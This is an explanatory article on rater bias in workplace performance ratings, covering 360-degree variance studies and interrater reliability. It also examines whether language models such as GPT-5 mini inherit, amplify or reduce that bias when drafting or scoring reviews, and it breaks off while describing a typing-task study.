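# Do Language Models Inherit or Amplify Rater Bias When Judging People at Work?

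## Performance ratings, rater bias and the jobs given to language models

A performance rating is a judgement, given as a number or grade, of how well someone has done their job over a set period, usually a year. Many employers use a five-point scale, on which 1 might mean "unsatisfactory" and 5 "outstanding", and ask for a few paragraphs explaining the choice. Ratings help employers set raises and bonuses and decide whom to promote, warn or dismiss.

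Most ratings start as one supervisor's judgement. The supervisor assigns the work and usually sees more of it than anyone else in authority. Using a second rater would take extra time, and often nobody else knows the job as well. Some employers also collect feedback from colleagues and subordinates, or hold calibration meetings, where managers compare and adjust their proposed scores before finalising them, though the discussion still tends to start from a score that one person chose.

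Performance ratings depend a good deal on who gives them. In *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse*, Dellarocas (2026) notes that managers often describe identical performance in very different ways, and attributes this to personal relationships, selective memory and skill at storytelling. Appraisal researchers use the term "idiosyncratic rater effect" for the part of a rating that other raters of the same person do not share. This effect made up a large part of the score in ratings of 4,492 managers.

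### Common rating errors

Two common rating habits are leniency, which means scoring everyone too high, and severity, which means scoring everyone too low. For example, a lenient manager who dreads discussing a 2 with an employee might give everyone on the team a 4 or a 5. Neither habit necessarily changes who ranks highest within a team. But when two teams share a bonus pot, an average worker under a lenient manager can outscore a good worker under a severe one.

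Central tendency is the habit of giving everyone middle scores. A manager might give a 3 both to a clerk who rescued a late project and to one who missed most deadlines, to avoid having to justify a higher or lower score. Halo means letting one general impression decide the scores on separate qualities. A manager might give a warm, punctual receptionist top marks for record-keeping without having looked at the records.

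A single review can't reveal rater bias, because a 4 from a lenient manager looks the same as a 4 that the employee earned. To tell them apart, an employer needs either ratings of the same person from several raters or a criterion, which is an independent standard such as a counted result or an expert panel.

### What a language model does with a manager's comments

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of text, much of it written by people, and then on example answers and feedback about its own answers, so that it follows instructions. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. If a manager pastes in comments about an employee and asks for a score from 1 to 5, the model has not observed the employee's work, and it returns a number that fits the comments,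 the instructions and the patterns it learned in training.

Human writing therefore affects the score in two ways. The first is through the source text, which the model reads before judging. If a manager calls one analyst "brilliant" and another, who did the same work, "reliable", the model has only those adjectives to go on. It may score the first analyst higher because people tend to write "brilliant" about those they rate highest. The second is through the training text, which reflects people's habits in describing men and women, or older and younger workers. Those habits can bias a score even when the manager's comments are even-handed.

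Peter Cassat, a partner at the law firm CM Law, told the trade publication HR Dive that if past reviews favoured some groups, a system that learned from them may replicate or even amplify the bias. This common concern applies best where an employer has trained a system on its own old reviews. A general-purpose chatbot has usually never seen those reviews, and would pick up the employer's bias from the comments it is given. In the same article, Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, was more hopeful. She suggested that a manager could remove the names from a review, paste it into a secure internal model and ask whether it is fair, or that an AI agent could check the manager's feedback against the person's past performance. Cassat and Summers were both predicting how a model would affect bias, and either could be right for a particular model and task.

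### Drafting, summarising and scoring

Language models can draft reviews, summarise feedback or score employees. In drafting, a manager supplies notes, and perhaps a score, and the model turns them into prose. The manager has already made the judgement, but the model's wording can strengthen or soften it. In summarising, the model condenses feedback from several people. Lynda Gratton of London Business School told Axios that AI can help with this (*Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds*, 2025). Bias can enter through selection. If five colleagues praise someone and one complains, a summary that gives the complaint half its length misrepresents the feedback without inventing anything. In scoring, the model acts as the rater by assigning the number itself, and its scores can show their own leniency bias or halo effect.

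Large employers that have publicly described their tools mostly say they use them for drafting. In June 2025, Citi began letting staff with access to its AI tools use them for self-evaluations, and that October it launched Citi Performance Assist for managers. Patricia Gould, the bank's head of total rewards, told HR Dive that managers used to collect information about each person from different systems and files, and that the tool now does this automatically and creates a first draft. Performance Assist therefore summarises as well as drafts, and it selects what to include before the manager sees the page. Employees can opt out, and fewer than 1% had done so. Gould took this as a sign that employees were comfortable with the tool, though some may hesitate to refuse a tool their boss likes.

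JPMorgan Chase followed in the same month. Its staff can prompt LLM Suite, the bank's in-house AI platform, to draft a year-end review, but the person submitting the review is still responsible for it. According to HR Grapevine's *JPMorgan introduces AI for staff performance reviews*, the bank will not use the system in pay or bonus decisions. The people who make those decisions may still see the model's wording if they read the reviews.

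HR Grapevine reports that staff at Boston Consulting Group spend 40% less time writing a review with AI. The business magazine Raconteur puts the reduction at "up to 40%" and also lists IBM among the companies with in-house tools for appraisals. Neither figure measures accuracy, and Dellarocas doubts that AI makes reviews more accurate. He argues that reviews managers draft with AI converge on the same fluent, confident tone, while the managers still work from incomplete observations and subjective impressions. Careless reviews used to look careless at least some of the time, but a promotion committee is less likely to notice one that a model has polished.

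The evidence that managers use language models for scoring comes mainly from surveys in which they report their own use, and the quality of those surveys varies a lot.

### How many managers use AI for reviews

The most recent figure comes from the company Headway, which surveyed 1,000 managers and found that 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. This is probably not evidence of a downward trend, although TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* (2026) called it a slight fall from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. The 41% appears to come from ZeroBounce, an email-verification company, whose survey TechRadar covered in *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI*. ZeroBounce questioned 1,000 US professionals, including ordinary employees as well as managers, and worded its questions differently. Those differences alone could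 easily explain the eight-point gap.

Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* covers scoring more directly. It reports an online poll of 1,342 US managers from June 2025. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Within this last group, 91% used it to assess performance, 78% to determine raises, 77% promotions and 64% dismissals. In the same group, 21% let AI make decisions without human input often or all the time, which is roughly 13% of everyone polled. These figures need some caution because Resume Builder is a CV-writing business that commissioned the poll for publicity, and "assess performance" covers a wide range of uses. As Axios pointed out, the managers could have been organising data for a review or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off.

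A better breakdown by job comes from SHRM, the American association for human-resources (HR) professionals, in its *AI Field Manual for Employers*. Its figures are far lower:

| Use of AI | Share of HR professionals |
|---|---|
| Helping managers word feedback | 9% |
| Checking draft feedback for vagueness, bias or missing examples | 6% |
| Combining ratings, goals and feedback to find trends | 6% |
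| Preparing calibration meetings with score distributions and evidence summaries | 4% |
| Spotting people who may be ready for promotion | 3% |

Calibration deserves more attention than the 4% in its row suggests. SHRM notes that calibration sets ratings and pay, and warns that an AI summary can anchor managers' judgments before discussion starts. The same summary reaches a whole group of managers at once.

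SHRM also ran a broader survey in December 2025, reported in *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the HR professionals surveyed, 39% had AI somewhere in their HR function, most often in recruiting (27%). The document gives two sample sizes, 1,908 and 1,722. SHRM drew the sample from its own research panel and did not weight it to match the wider profession. Business Report's *How AI can polish performance reviews, or undermine them* says SHRM estimates that about 13% of organisations use AI in their review processes, and adds that informal use may be higher.

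Informal use probably explains much of the gap between these figures and the polls of managers, because an HR department knows what software it bought but may not know that a manager is using ChatGPT. Predictive Index, a company that sells personality assessments to employers, surveyed 399 managers in July 2026, and 44% admitted entering employees' names or performance details into public AI tools, according to HRD's *Should managers be using AI for difficult conversations?*. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) likewise says that AI-written reviews are already in circulation, whether or not employers approve.

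The OECD survey has the best sample, with representative data from more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of firms in the United States used software to evaluate workers, compared with an average of 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. But the OECD counted any software that sets targets, rewards or sanctions performance, or keeps a leaderboard, whether or not it involves AI. That definition includes a call-centre screen that ranks staff by calls answered, but excludes a manager's use of ChatGPT to draft reviews. None of these surveys both uses a representative sample and separates drafting, summarising and scoring. Drafting is clearly widespread, but it is still unknown how often a model's score becomes an employee's rating.

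Managers also disagree about whether such tools reduce bias. In the OECD survey, US managers commonly believed that the software makes decisions less biased, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or a net increase in bias. In the Resume Builder poll, 71% of those using AI to manage people were confident that it could make fair and unbiased decisions. Finding out who is right requires comparing the bias that goes into a model with the bias that comes out.

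### Reduce, inherit, amplify

Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, perform equally well, but their manager likes Ana more and writes more favourable comments about her. A reader who took the comments at face value would give Ana 4.0 on a five-point scale and Ben 3.6. Since their work was equally good, the entire 0.4-point gap is bias.

A model then reads the comments and scores both people. If it gives Ana 3.9 and Ben 3.7, the gap is 0.2 and the model has reduced the bias. If it gives 4.0 and 3.6, the gap is 0.4 and the model has inherited the bias. If it gives 4.1 and 3.5, the gap has grown to 0.6 and the model has amplified the bias. A draft or summary may have no score, but the same comparison works if independent readers score the text before and after the model works on it.

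A rating gap that doesn't come from the manager's comments is a new bias, introduced by the model. For example, the model might read the same comments once under Ana's name and once under Ben's, and rate Ana 0.2 higher on average.

Bias that a model adds itself can look like amplification of the manager's bias. A gap of 0.6 might consist of 0.4 from the comments and 0.2 from the names, and swapping the names on the two sets of comments separates them. Ben's cooler comments now put Ana 0.4 behind, but her name still adds 0.2, so the gap becomes −0.2. Half the sum of the two results, (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2, gives the effect of the name, 0.2. Half the difference, (0.6 + 0.2) ÷ 2, gives the effect of the comments, 0.4. This model inherited the manager's bias in full and added some of its own, so it needs a different remedy than a model that exaggerates whatever it reads. The method assumes that the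 two effects add up, and it needs averages over many pairs because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, either. A model with a strong central tendency might pull every score halfway towards 3. That shrinks the unfair gap between Ana and Ben from 0.4 to 0.2, but it also shrinks a real gap of 1.0 between a strong worker and a weak one to 0.5. The bias is still 40% of the real difference, and an employer who ranks staff by score would get the same ranking. Measuring the gap also can't detect uniform leniency, because a model that adds 0.3 to both scores leaves the gap unchanged. That error matters only when someone compares Ana and Ben with people whom another rater scored.

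The example assumes that two employees performed equally, which is the hardest condition to meet because employers can rarely be sure of it. Researchers have therefore mostly worked with laboratory tasks, job applications and essays, where they can hold the work constant or check it against a criterion.

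## How much of a rating comes from the rater: 360-degree ratings of 4,492 managers

Psychologists can estimate the size of the idiosyncratic rater effect without knowing how well an employee performed, by comparing several people's ratings of that employee. They have mostly used 360-degree feedback, in which superiors, peers and subordinates rate a manager.

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two sets of 360-degree ratings, one of 2,350 managers and one of 2,142. Each manager had seven raters: two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager themselves. Each rater scored the manager on three dimensions (broad areas of performance, such as human relations), so each manager received 21 scores.

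These ratings were meant to help the managers develop. Ellington and Wilson (2017) point out in *The Performance Appraisal Milieu* that ratings tend to be higher when a promotion or other official decision depends on them, so the results may not carry over exactly to a yearly appraisal that decides someone's bonus.

### Five parts of a score

Scullen and his co-authors treated each score as a sum:

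score = average score + G + D + P + R + E

G is the ratee's general performance, which affects all 21 scores. D is the ratee's performance on one dimension, which affects all seven raters' scores on that dimension. P is the rater's organisational perspective, meaning what raters at the same level have in common. For example, both subordinates might know how the manager runs a team meeting, while neither boss does. R is the idiosyncratic rater effect, the rater's own tendency, which affects all three of that rater's scores. E is random error, such as a misread question, which affects only one score.

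Suppose the average score for technical skill is 3.5 and a boss gives one manager 4.5. The extra point might consist of 0.3 for general performance, 0.1 for technical skill in particular, 0.2 for the way bosses see this manager, 0.5 for this boss's own tendency and −0.1 for random error. The first three parts would also apply to the other boss's rating, which would be 4.1 plus that boss's own tendency and random error.

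Nobody can split a single real score like this. With thousands of managers, though, researchers can estimate how much each part contributes to the differences between scores. They measure those differences by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If the five parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up:

Var(score) = Var(G) + Var(D) + Var(P) + Var(R) + Var(E)

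Dividing each term by the total gives its share. If R's share is 60%, R accounts for 60% of the variance in that group's ratings. This doesn't mean that 60% of any one person's points come from the rater. The share also depends on who is in the group. If all the managers in a sample perform about equally well, G will be small and R's share will be larger, even though the raters are no more biased than usual.

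### How correlations separate the parts

The correlations between scores show how the split works. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, published them for a larger group of 22,420 managers, who also had two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and a self-rating. Three averages are enough for a rough calculation:

- Scores from different raters on different dimensions have little in common except G. They correlated at 0.15, so G accounts for roughly 15% of the variance.
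- Scores from different raters on the same dimension share both G and D. They correlated at 0.21, which leaves about 6% for D.
- Scores from one rater on different dimensions share G, P and R. They correlated at 0.81, which leaves about 66% for P and R together.

The remaining 13% is random error. To separate P from R, researchers compare how well raters at the same level agree with how well raters at different levels agree. If two bosses agree with each other more than a boss agrees with a subordinate, the extra agreement is attributed to P. In this group, the overall impressions of two raters correlated at 0.27 on average when they were at the same level and 0.16 when they were at different levels.

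One boss's scores for quite different skills correlated at 0.81, while two people's scores for the same skill correlated at only 0.21. Halo would produce this gap. Some of the likeness among one boss's scores could be real, since a manager who is good at one thing is often good at others. But real all-round ability should also raise other raters' scores, and the correlation between different raters' scores for different skills was only 0.15.

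Scullen and colleagues did not work from three averages. They fitted a statistical model to all the correlations at once and got these shares:

| Part of the score | 2,350 managers | 2,142 managers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratee's performance, general and by dimension (G + D) | 21% | 25% |
| Rater's own tendencies (R) | 62% | 53% |
| Organisational viewpoint (P), by subtraction | about 6% | about 4% |
| Random error (E) | 11% | 18% |

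In both groups, the rater's own tendencies accounted for more than twice as much variance in ratings as the rated person's performance. Viewpoint had a small effect on bosses' and subordinates' ratings and none on peers'.

R includes several habits that people would call rater bias. A boss who gives everyone high scores and a boss who is fond of one particular manager both produce three high scores that other raters don't match, and the design can't separate the two. The difference matters to employers because adjusting a lenient boss's scores downwards would correct the leniency but leave the favouritism in place.

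### Why the published shares differ

Two years earlier, Mount, Judge and colleagues (1998) had estimated the rater's share at about 71% in *Trait, Rater and Level Effects in 360-Degree Performance Ratings*. They also had 2,350 managers, very probably the same ones as in Scullen's larger sample. A model with a separate factor for each of the seven raters fitted much better than a model with one factor for each level, so they concluded that ratings depend more on the individual rater than on the rater's level. But neither model included both effects, so anything that two bosses agreed on because they were both bosses was counted in the rater's share.

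Hoffman and colleagues reanalysed Mount's data with a model that allowed for both. Leaving out self-ratings, they attributed 49% of the variance to the individual rater and 25% to the level, which makes 74%. The total had hardly moved from Mount's 71%, but a third of it now had a different label. They ran the same model on their own 22,420 managers, with these results for both groups:

| Who gave the rating | Rater's own tendencies | Viewpoint shared at that level | Ratee's performance (G + D) |
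|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 43% and 56% | 30% and 21% | 12% and 10% |
| Peer | 53% and 64% | 20% and 17% | 8% and 8% |
| Subordinate | 52% and 58% | 24% and 20% | 7% and 13% |

Each cell gives Mount's 2,350 managers first and the 22,420 second.

Viewpoint accounts for much more of the variance here than in Scullen's results. Hoffman and colleagues attribute the difference to Scullen's statistical technique, which tends to credit too much to performance when rater effects are strong and correlated. In their own model, though, the viewpoints of bosses and peers correlated at about 0.86, and a viewpoint that both groups nearly share is hard to distinguish from general performance. That probably explains why general performance accounted for only 3.5% of the variance on average, compared with 13.5% in Scullen's study.

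Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2020) add in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* that Hoffman's team picked two raters per level at random for each manager, and that another random pick might have given a different result.

The amount of agreement between raters is more certain than how to label it. Hoffman and colleagues added up all the variance that raters shared, whether it counted as general performance, a dimension or a viewpoint. The total was 31% of the variance in Scullen's study and 32% in their own, so a bit under a third of the variation in 360-degree scores reflects something that other raters would also have seen.

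Popular accounts have made the case sound stronger than it is. Harvard Business Review's *Most HR Data Is Bad Data* (2021) cites three separate studies that put the rater's share at 71%, 58% and 55%. It concludes that a rating reveals a lot about the rater and not really anything about the ratee, but a third of the variance, while disappointing, is a good deal more than nothing. The three figures are the averages from Mount, Scullen and Hoffman, and they aren't independent, because Hoffman's average includes Mount's managers and probably Scullen's. The article also puts every other factor at 20% or less, although viewpoint averaged 22% in Hoffman's study.

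### Supervisors: from 43% to 58%

The figures for supervisors are the most useful to an employer. Ellington and Wilson report that between 43% (Scullen and Hoffman) and 58% (O'Neill and colleagues, 2012) of a rating is specific to the individual supervisor.

Most of that range can arise even when the method stays the same. Hoffman and colleagues used the same statistical model for both groups of managers and still got 43% for bosses in one group and 56% in the other. The two groups were rated on different questionnaires and worked for different organisations.

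O'Neill and colleagues also divided the variance differently, separating the effects of ratees, raters and particular pairings of the two, whereas Hoffman's figure combines a boss's general rating habits with the boss's reaction to one manager. In O'Neill's data, ratings also depended on how well the rater knew the person and how many people the rater had to evaluate. A supervisor who has 30 reviews to write and rarely sees the night shift may give unreliable ratings without favouring anyone.

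Ellington and Wilson separated differences between supervisors from differences between their units in ratings from a large state law-enforcement organisation. They concluded that much of the variation that seems to come from individual raters may come from their units. Waldman and colleagues (1990) had earlier found that departments accounted for about 10% of the variance in supervisors' ratings. If everyone in one department regards a 3 as a good score, each supervisor there will look severe to an outsider. A scoring model trained on such ratings, with each person's department as an input, could learn to give everyone in that department lower scores.

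More recent work has produced a similar estimate. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability in Supervisor Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2022) analysed ratings of two groups of 392 and 342 employees. Rater-related effects explained more than 49% of the variance in both groups. General performance explained more than 27%, a much larger share than in Hoffman's study, and the separate dimensions explained between 1% and 11%.

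### How closely two supervisors agree

Interrater reliability, the correlation between two raters' scores of the same people, is a simpler measure of the same problem because it needs no model of where the disagreement comes from. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found a reliability of 0.52 for supervisors' ratings of overall job performance. Peers agreed with each other less than supervisors did. The supervisor figure rested on 40 studies covering 14,650 people, according to *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings, the Best Estimate Is Still .52* (Shen, Cucina and colleagues, 2014), which also lists other estimates between 0.45 and 0.60. A 2016 analysis, *Corrections for criterion reliability in validity generalization*, combined three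 earlier meta-analyses and also found 0.52.

Newer meta-analyses report higher interrater reliability. In *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier averages were too low because they included mismatched pairs, such as a direct supervisor and a more senior leader who rarely sees the employee. They kept only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the person, and the average rose to 0.65. It was 0.67 when the ratings were for research and 0.60 when the employer used them.

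The most recent one, *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), also gives 0.65. It covers 132 samples and weights them so that a few very large studies don't dominate the result. The correlation was 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and 0.57 for managers, so the article advises against using any single overall figure.

So 0.52 now looks too low for supervisors in general, but only slightly too low for those who rate managers. Most of the literature still uses it. Even at 0.65, two supervisors who both know the same employees' work will often rank them differently.

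The correlation of 0.52 between two bosses' ratings reflects more than the manager's performance, which Scullen found makes up only 21% to 25% of the variance. Bosses also share a viewpoint, which counts towards their correlation. In Hoffman's two groups, performance and the bosses' viewpoint together make up 42% and 31% of the variance, equivalent to correlations of 0.42 and 0.31. These are still below 0.52, probably because they concern separate dimensions instead of overall performance, and because managers are harder to rate consistently than other staff.

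### What averaging several raters achieves

If raters disagree for reasons of their own, averaging their scores should help. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much. Let r be the correlation between two single raters, so that a share r of each score is common to both and a share 1 − r is not. Averaging k raters leaves the common part as it was. The rest partly cancels out, because one rater's generosity offsets another's severity, and its variance shrinks to (1 − r) ÷ k. The reliability of the average is the common part divided by the total:

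reliability of k raters = r ÷ [r + (1 − r) ÷ k] = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With r at 0.52, two raters give a reliability of 1.04 ÷ 1.52, or 0.68. Three give 0.76, and five give 2.60 ÷ 3.08, or 0.84. The second rater adds 0.16, more than any later rater, and the fifth adds only about 0.03. With the newer figure of 0.65, two raters would reach 0.79 and five would reach 0.90.

The formula assumes that the raters are about equally good and that their errors are independent. The errors aren't independent if the raters discuss the employee first, or if they are copies of one language model that make the same mistakes. The formula also treats everything the raters agree on as correct. If all five supervisors underrate people who work from home, averaging their ratings makes the result more consistent but doesn't reduce the bias.

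### Is the disagreement error?

Canceling out the part of a rating that raters don't share assumes that this part is error. Psychologists have argued about this assumption for more than 25 years. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, objected that raters differ in systematic ways, which are not random measurement error. Two supervisors may have different positions, different relationships with the employee and different political reasons for giving a high or low score. Some of these differences would distort a rating, but others would make it more informative, and the correlation between the two supervisors' ratings doesn't separate them.

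Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that interrater correlations do measure reliability. They argued that leniency, halo, passing moods and random slips should count as error, as they do in these correlations, and that Murphy and DeShon's argument would also rule out the standard measurement models for most other psychological measures. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that the field had moved on from those models and that a theory of measurement should reflect how people arrive at a rating.

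The technical argument rests on a practical question about what an employer wants a rating to measure. Shen and colleagues concede that two raters may reliably assess different aspects of someone's work. They argue that an organisation should still care about the part of the ratings on which supervisors agree, since it hires people to do well under whichever supervisor they get. That standard is sensible for choosing a hiring test but less suitable for an annual review, which covers a particular year's work, because one supervisor may have seen the part that went badly.

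Jackson and colleagues (2022) describe two supervisors who both know an employee well, one from client meetings and the other from logistics. If the employee is excellent with clients and poor at logistics, ratings of 5 and 2 could both be accurate. Lance and colleagues (2008) make a similar argument about groups of raters. They say researchers may have mistaken differences between bosses, peers and subordinates for bias because they borrowed a statistical method that treats any difference between sources as contamination.

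Scullen told Fortune (2015) that much of the variation comes from raters' different opinions of how important a skill like strategic planning is, or from how good they are at it themselves. A boss who values planning highly isn't making a mistake about the employee, but the employee's score still depends on which boss they have.

The best evidence that opportunity to observe matters comes from jobs where two raters watch the same person at the same time. Burke and colleagues (2014), whose work Jackson's team describes, reported provisional reliabilities of around 0.8 for such designs in fields like healthcare and occupational safety. That is well above 0.52 or 0.65, which suggests that raters sometimes disagree because they have seen different work. But it may also be easier to agree on whether a nurse followed a procedure than on whether a manager leads well. Jackson and colleagues also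 note that even highly trained assessors make errors of judgement when watching candidates do standardised exercises. They conclude that only some rater variance is useful information, and that there is no clear guidance on how much. They estimate that if even a moderate share is useful, supervisors' ratings would be noticeably closer to accepted standards of reliability.

### What this means for a model that learns from ratings

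Suppose first that the disagreement is mostly error. An employer trains a model on ratings by 500 managers, using work records that contain no information about who gave the rating. Each manager's quirks are largely unrelated to the records. With enough examples, the quirks tend to cancel out, much as they do when several raters' scores are averaged, and the model mainly learns what the managers reward in common. It could match that shared judgement more closely than the individual ratings do. Biases that most of the managers share would remain.

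The result changes if the model is also given each manager's comments. A manager who is unusually fond of an employee is likely to give a high score and write a warm comment, so the model can learn to reproduce the fondness. Ratings from a single manager have the same problem even without comments, because no one else's judgement offsets that manager's priorities.

Unreliable ratings also make it harder to check a model. Shen and colleagues note that if a single supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.52, even a perfect measure of performance would correlate with them at only √0.52, or 0.72. The maximum for a single peer's ratings is 0.65. An employer who tests a model against one supervisor's scores and gets a correlation of 0.70 might therefore mistake an excellent model for a mediocre one. A correlation of 0.90 would be suspicious, because the model has probably picked up the supervisor's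 rating habits as well as the employees' performance. Averaging two independent supervisors' scores would raise the maximum to 0.83.

If raters are mostly seeing different parts of the job, that ceiling is no longer reliable. A model could correlate with one supervisor at more than 0.72 because it has learned something true that only this supervisor sees. A low correlation wouldn't prove the model wrong either, since its input might have covered logistics while the supervisor was judging client meetings. An employer would need to know what each rater had observed before choosing a criterion. Training a model to predict a single averaged score would lose information, so it would be better to have the model predict bosses', peers' and subordinates' ratings separately.

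Either way, a general-purpose chatbot that reads one manager's comments has only that manager's view to work from, and asking it to score the same comments five times doesn't add any other observer's view.

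## A model rates chief executives, job applications and typing work

A language model's own rating tendencies are easier to see when it rates people without reading a manager's comments. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, three kinds of material: the names of chief executives, job applications, and counts of typists' correct answers. They told it to reply with only a number and checked the scores for leniency and central tendency.

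For comparison, they collected rating distributions that earlier researchers had published from firms with five-point scales. Managers in those firms rarely used the two lowest grades. Most employees got a 3 or a 4, and far more scored above 3 than below it.

### Chief executives

The model first rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The prompt contained the executive's name, the company and the scale, but no information about results. On a scale with ordinary labels, from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", about 60% of the executives got a 3 ("Meets Expectations"). Almost nobody got a 1, and the average was 3.41.

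An average above 3 could be right on such a scale, because the labels don't specify how many people belong in each grade. Rilke and Sliwka therefore tried a second scale, on which 5 meant the best fifth of S&P 500 chief executives and 1 the worst fifth. Each grade should then hold about 100 people, and the average should be 3. The model gave the lowest grade to one of the 501 executives (0.2%) and the second-lowest to 3.4%. The average rose to 3.57.

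Missing information may explain some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists the model's knowledge cutoff as May 31, 2024, and the paper doesn't mention web search, so the model had information on at most the first five months of the year it was rating. A careful person who knew so little might also give nearly everyone a 3, since a middle score is never off by more than two grades. That would explain why scores cluster at 3, but not why so many more executives scored above 3 than below it.

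The comparison with firms is also loose because no human rated these executives on the same scale. The study shows that the model's scores have a similar distribution to managers' scores, but it can't show that the model inherited a particular bias from anyone.

### Job applications with a set quality level

Nobody has a correct ranking of chief executives, so for the second study Rilke and Sliwka used job applications whose quality they set themselves. They had GPT-5 mini write short applications for three entry-level jobs: business analyst, engineering trainee and software developer. They randomly assigned each application one of five quality levels, from the bottom 20% to the top 20%. A separate run of the same model then rated the applications without being given the levels.

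The weakest level was easy to recognise. One applicant for the analyst job had used Excel "a bit" and hoped to "probably contribute in small ways". A top-level applicant for the same job listed SQL, Power BI and Python, and claimed to have improved forecast accuracy by up to 15%.

On the scale with ordinary labels, the model still gave most of the weakest applications a 2 or a 3, and most of those one level up a 3 or a 4. It rated strong applications more accurately, so the leniency helped weak applicants most and narrowed the gap between them and the strong ones. When the model read one application at a time, its score differed from the set level by 0.75 points on average. Giving every application a 3 would have been off by about 1.2 on average, so the model's scores did reflect real differences.

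The scale based on fifths improved the distribution of scores more than their accuracy. When the model rated five applications together on this scale, it put about 20% of them in each grade, as intended. (IZA@LISER's *AI as the evaluator* (2026), a summary of the research, says the model still tended to avoid using the bottom grade for applications, but the paper's result for groups of five contradicts this.) Yet the choice of scale made almost no difference to the average error. An employer who imposes a fixed distribution can therefore get the right number of people in each grade while grading many of them incorrectly.

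Using the same model to write and judge the applications probably made the task easier. The set level is the quality the model was told to produce, and no human checked whether the applications matched it. A model may also recognise its own idea of a bad application more easily than a real one. But models tend to score their own writing too high, which could explain some of the leniency. The published prompt also mistakenly describes the second-best level as the "second-worst quality tier". If the model received that wording, some applications at this level may be weaker than their label.

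### Rating people in groups

Rilke and Sliwka also gave the model people in random groups of three or five and asked for a score for each person. Scores spread out more in both studies, but the averages moved in opposite directions:

| What the model rated | Scale | Alone | In threes | In fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Labels | 3.41 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| Chief executives | Fifths | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.68 |
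| Applications of middle quality | Labels | 3.71 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Applications of middle quality | Fifths | 3.68 | 3.58 | 3.19 |

The figures for applications come from the paper's regressions, which hold quality constant.

According to the paper, a comparison counteracts whichever bias was stronger to begin with. Suppose five executives would each get a 3 on their own. When the model rates them side by side, it hardly ever gives a 1 or a 2, so it separates them by raising two of them to a 4, and the average rises from 3.0 to 3.4. Five applications might start at 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. There is little room above these scores, so the model separates the applications by lowering the weaker ones, perhaps to give 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the average falls from 4.2 to 3.8.

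This explanation fits the results, but Rilke and Sliwka came up with it after seeing them. It also overstates how much the group format helped with the executives. On the scale based on fifths, their average rating should have been 3, and rating them in groups moved it further from 3. Even in groups of five, only 0.8% of executives, or four people, got the lowest grade. The studies also gave the model different material to compare. A weak application looks worse next to a strong one, but five executives' names give the model nothing new to read, and the comparison may have favoured the more famous ones.

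Groups of five did make the ratings of applications more accurate. On the scale with labels, the average error fell by 0.24, from 0.75 to 0.51. Scores fell by 0.27, so nearly all the improvement seems to have come from lowering scores that had been too high. On the scale based on fifths, scores fell by 0.49 but the error fell by only 0.16, so many of those reductions must have been too large or made to the wrong applications.

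*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a similar result for models that review research papers. Having the models compare papers improved the overall level of their scores but not the order in which they ranked the papers. For an employer, group rating would then be useful for correcting leniency but less useful for deciding which of two employees deserves a promotion.

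Bunched scores are a problem in other settings too. In *You're Hired* (2026), a model interviewed ten other AI models and gave each of them 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality. The researchers then had it re-score the candidates side by side and told it not to give identical scores unless the answers were truly indistinguishable. Such an instruction guarantees a spread, but if used on staff, it could also lead the model to give different scores to people who perform equally well.

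Rilke and Sliwka recommend that employers have models rate staff in batches. The main risk is that an employee's score then depends on who else is in the batch. In *Judged in Company* (2026), two small models changed their verdicts on an item when the researchers swapped the surrounding texts or the preceding verdicts. An average engineer could lose half a grade if rated alongside four excellent colleagues. Rating everyone in several random batches and averaging the scores would reduce this effect.

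### Typists, and the best possible guess

The third study uses data from *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2024), in which 780 people hired on Amazon MTurk, a website for small online jobs, typed the text shown in hard-to-read images. Each worker got ten pages of ten images, with 17 to 25 seconds per page. True performance, the study's objective criterion, was the percentage of the 100 images that a worker typed correctly.

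Other MTurk users acted as supervisors, and each rated one worker from 0 to 100. In the two versions that Rilke and Sliwka used, the supervisor saw the worker's result on one randomly chosen page out of ten. The supervisor also knew that workers averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15.5 points. The rating had no effect on the worker's pay in one version, while each point added two cents in the other. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5 mini the same information and instructions.

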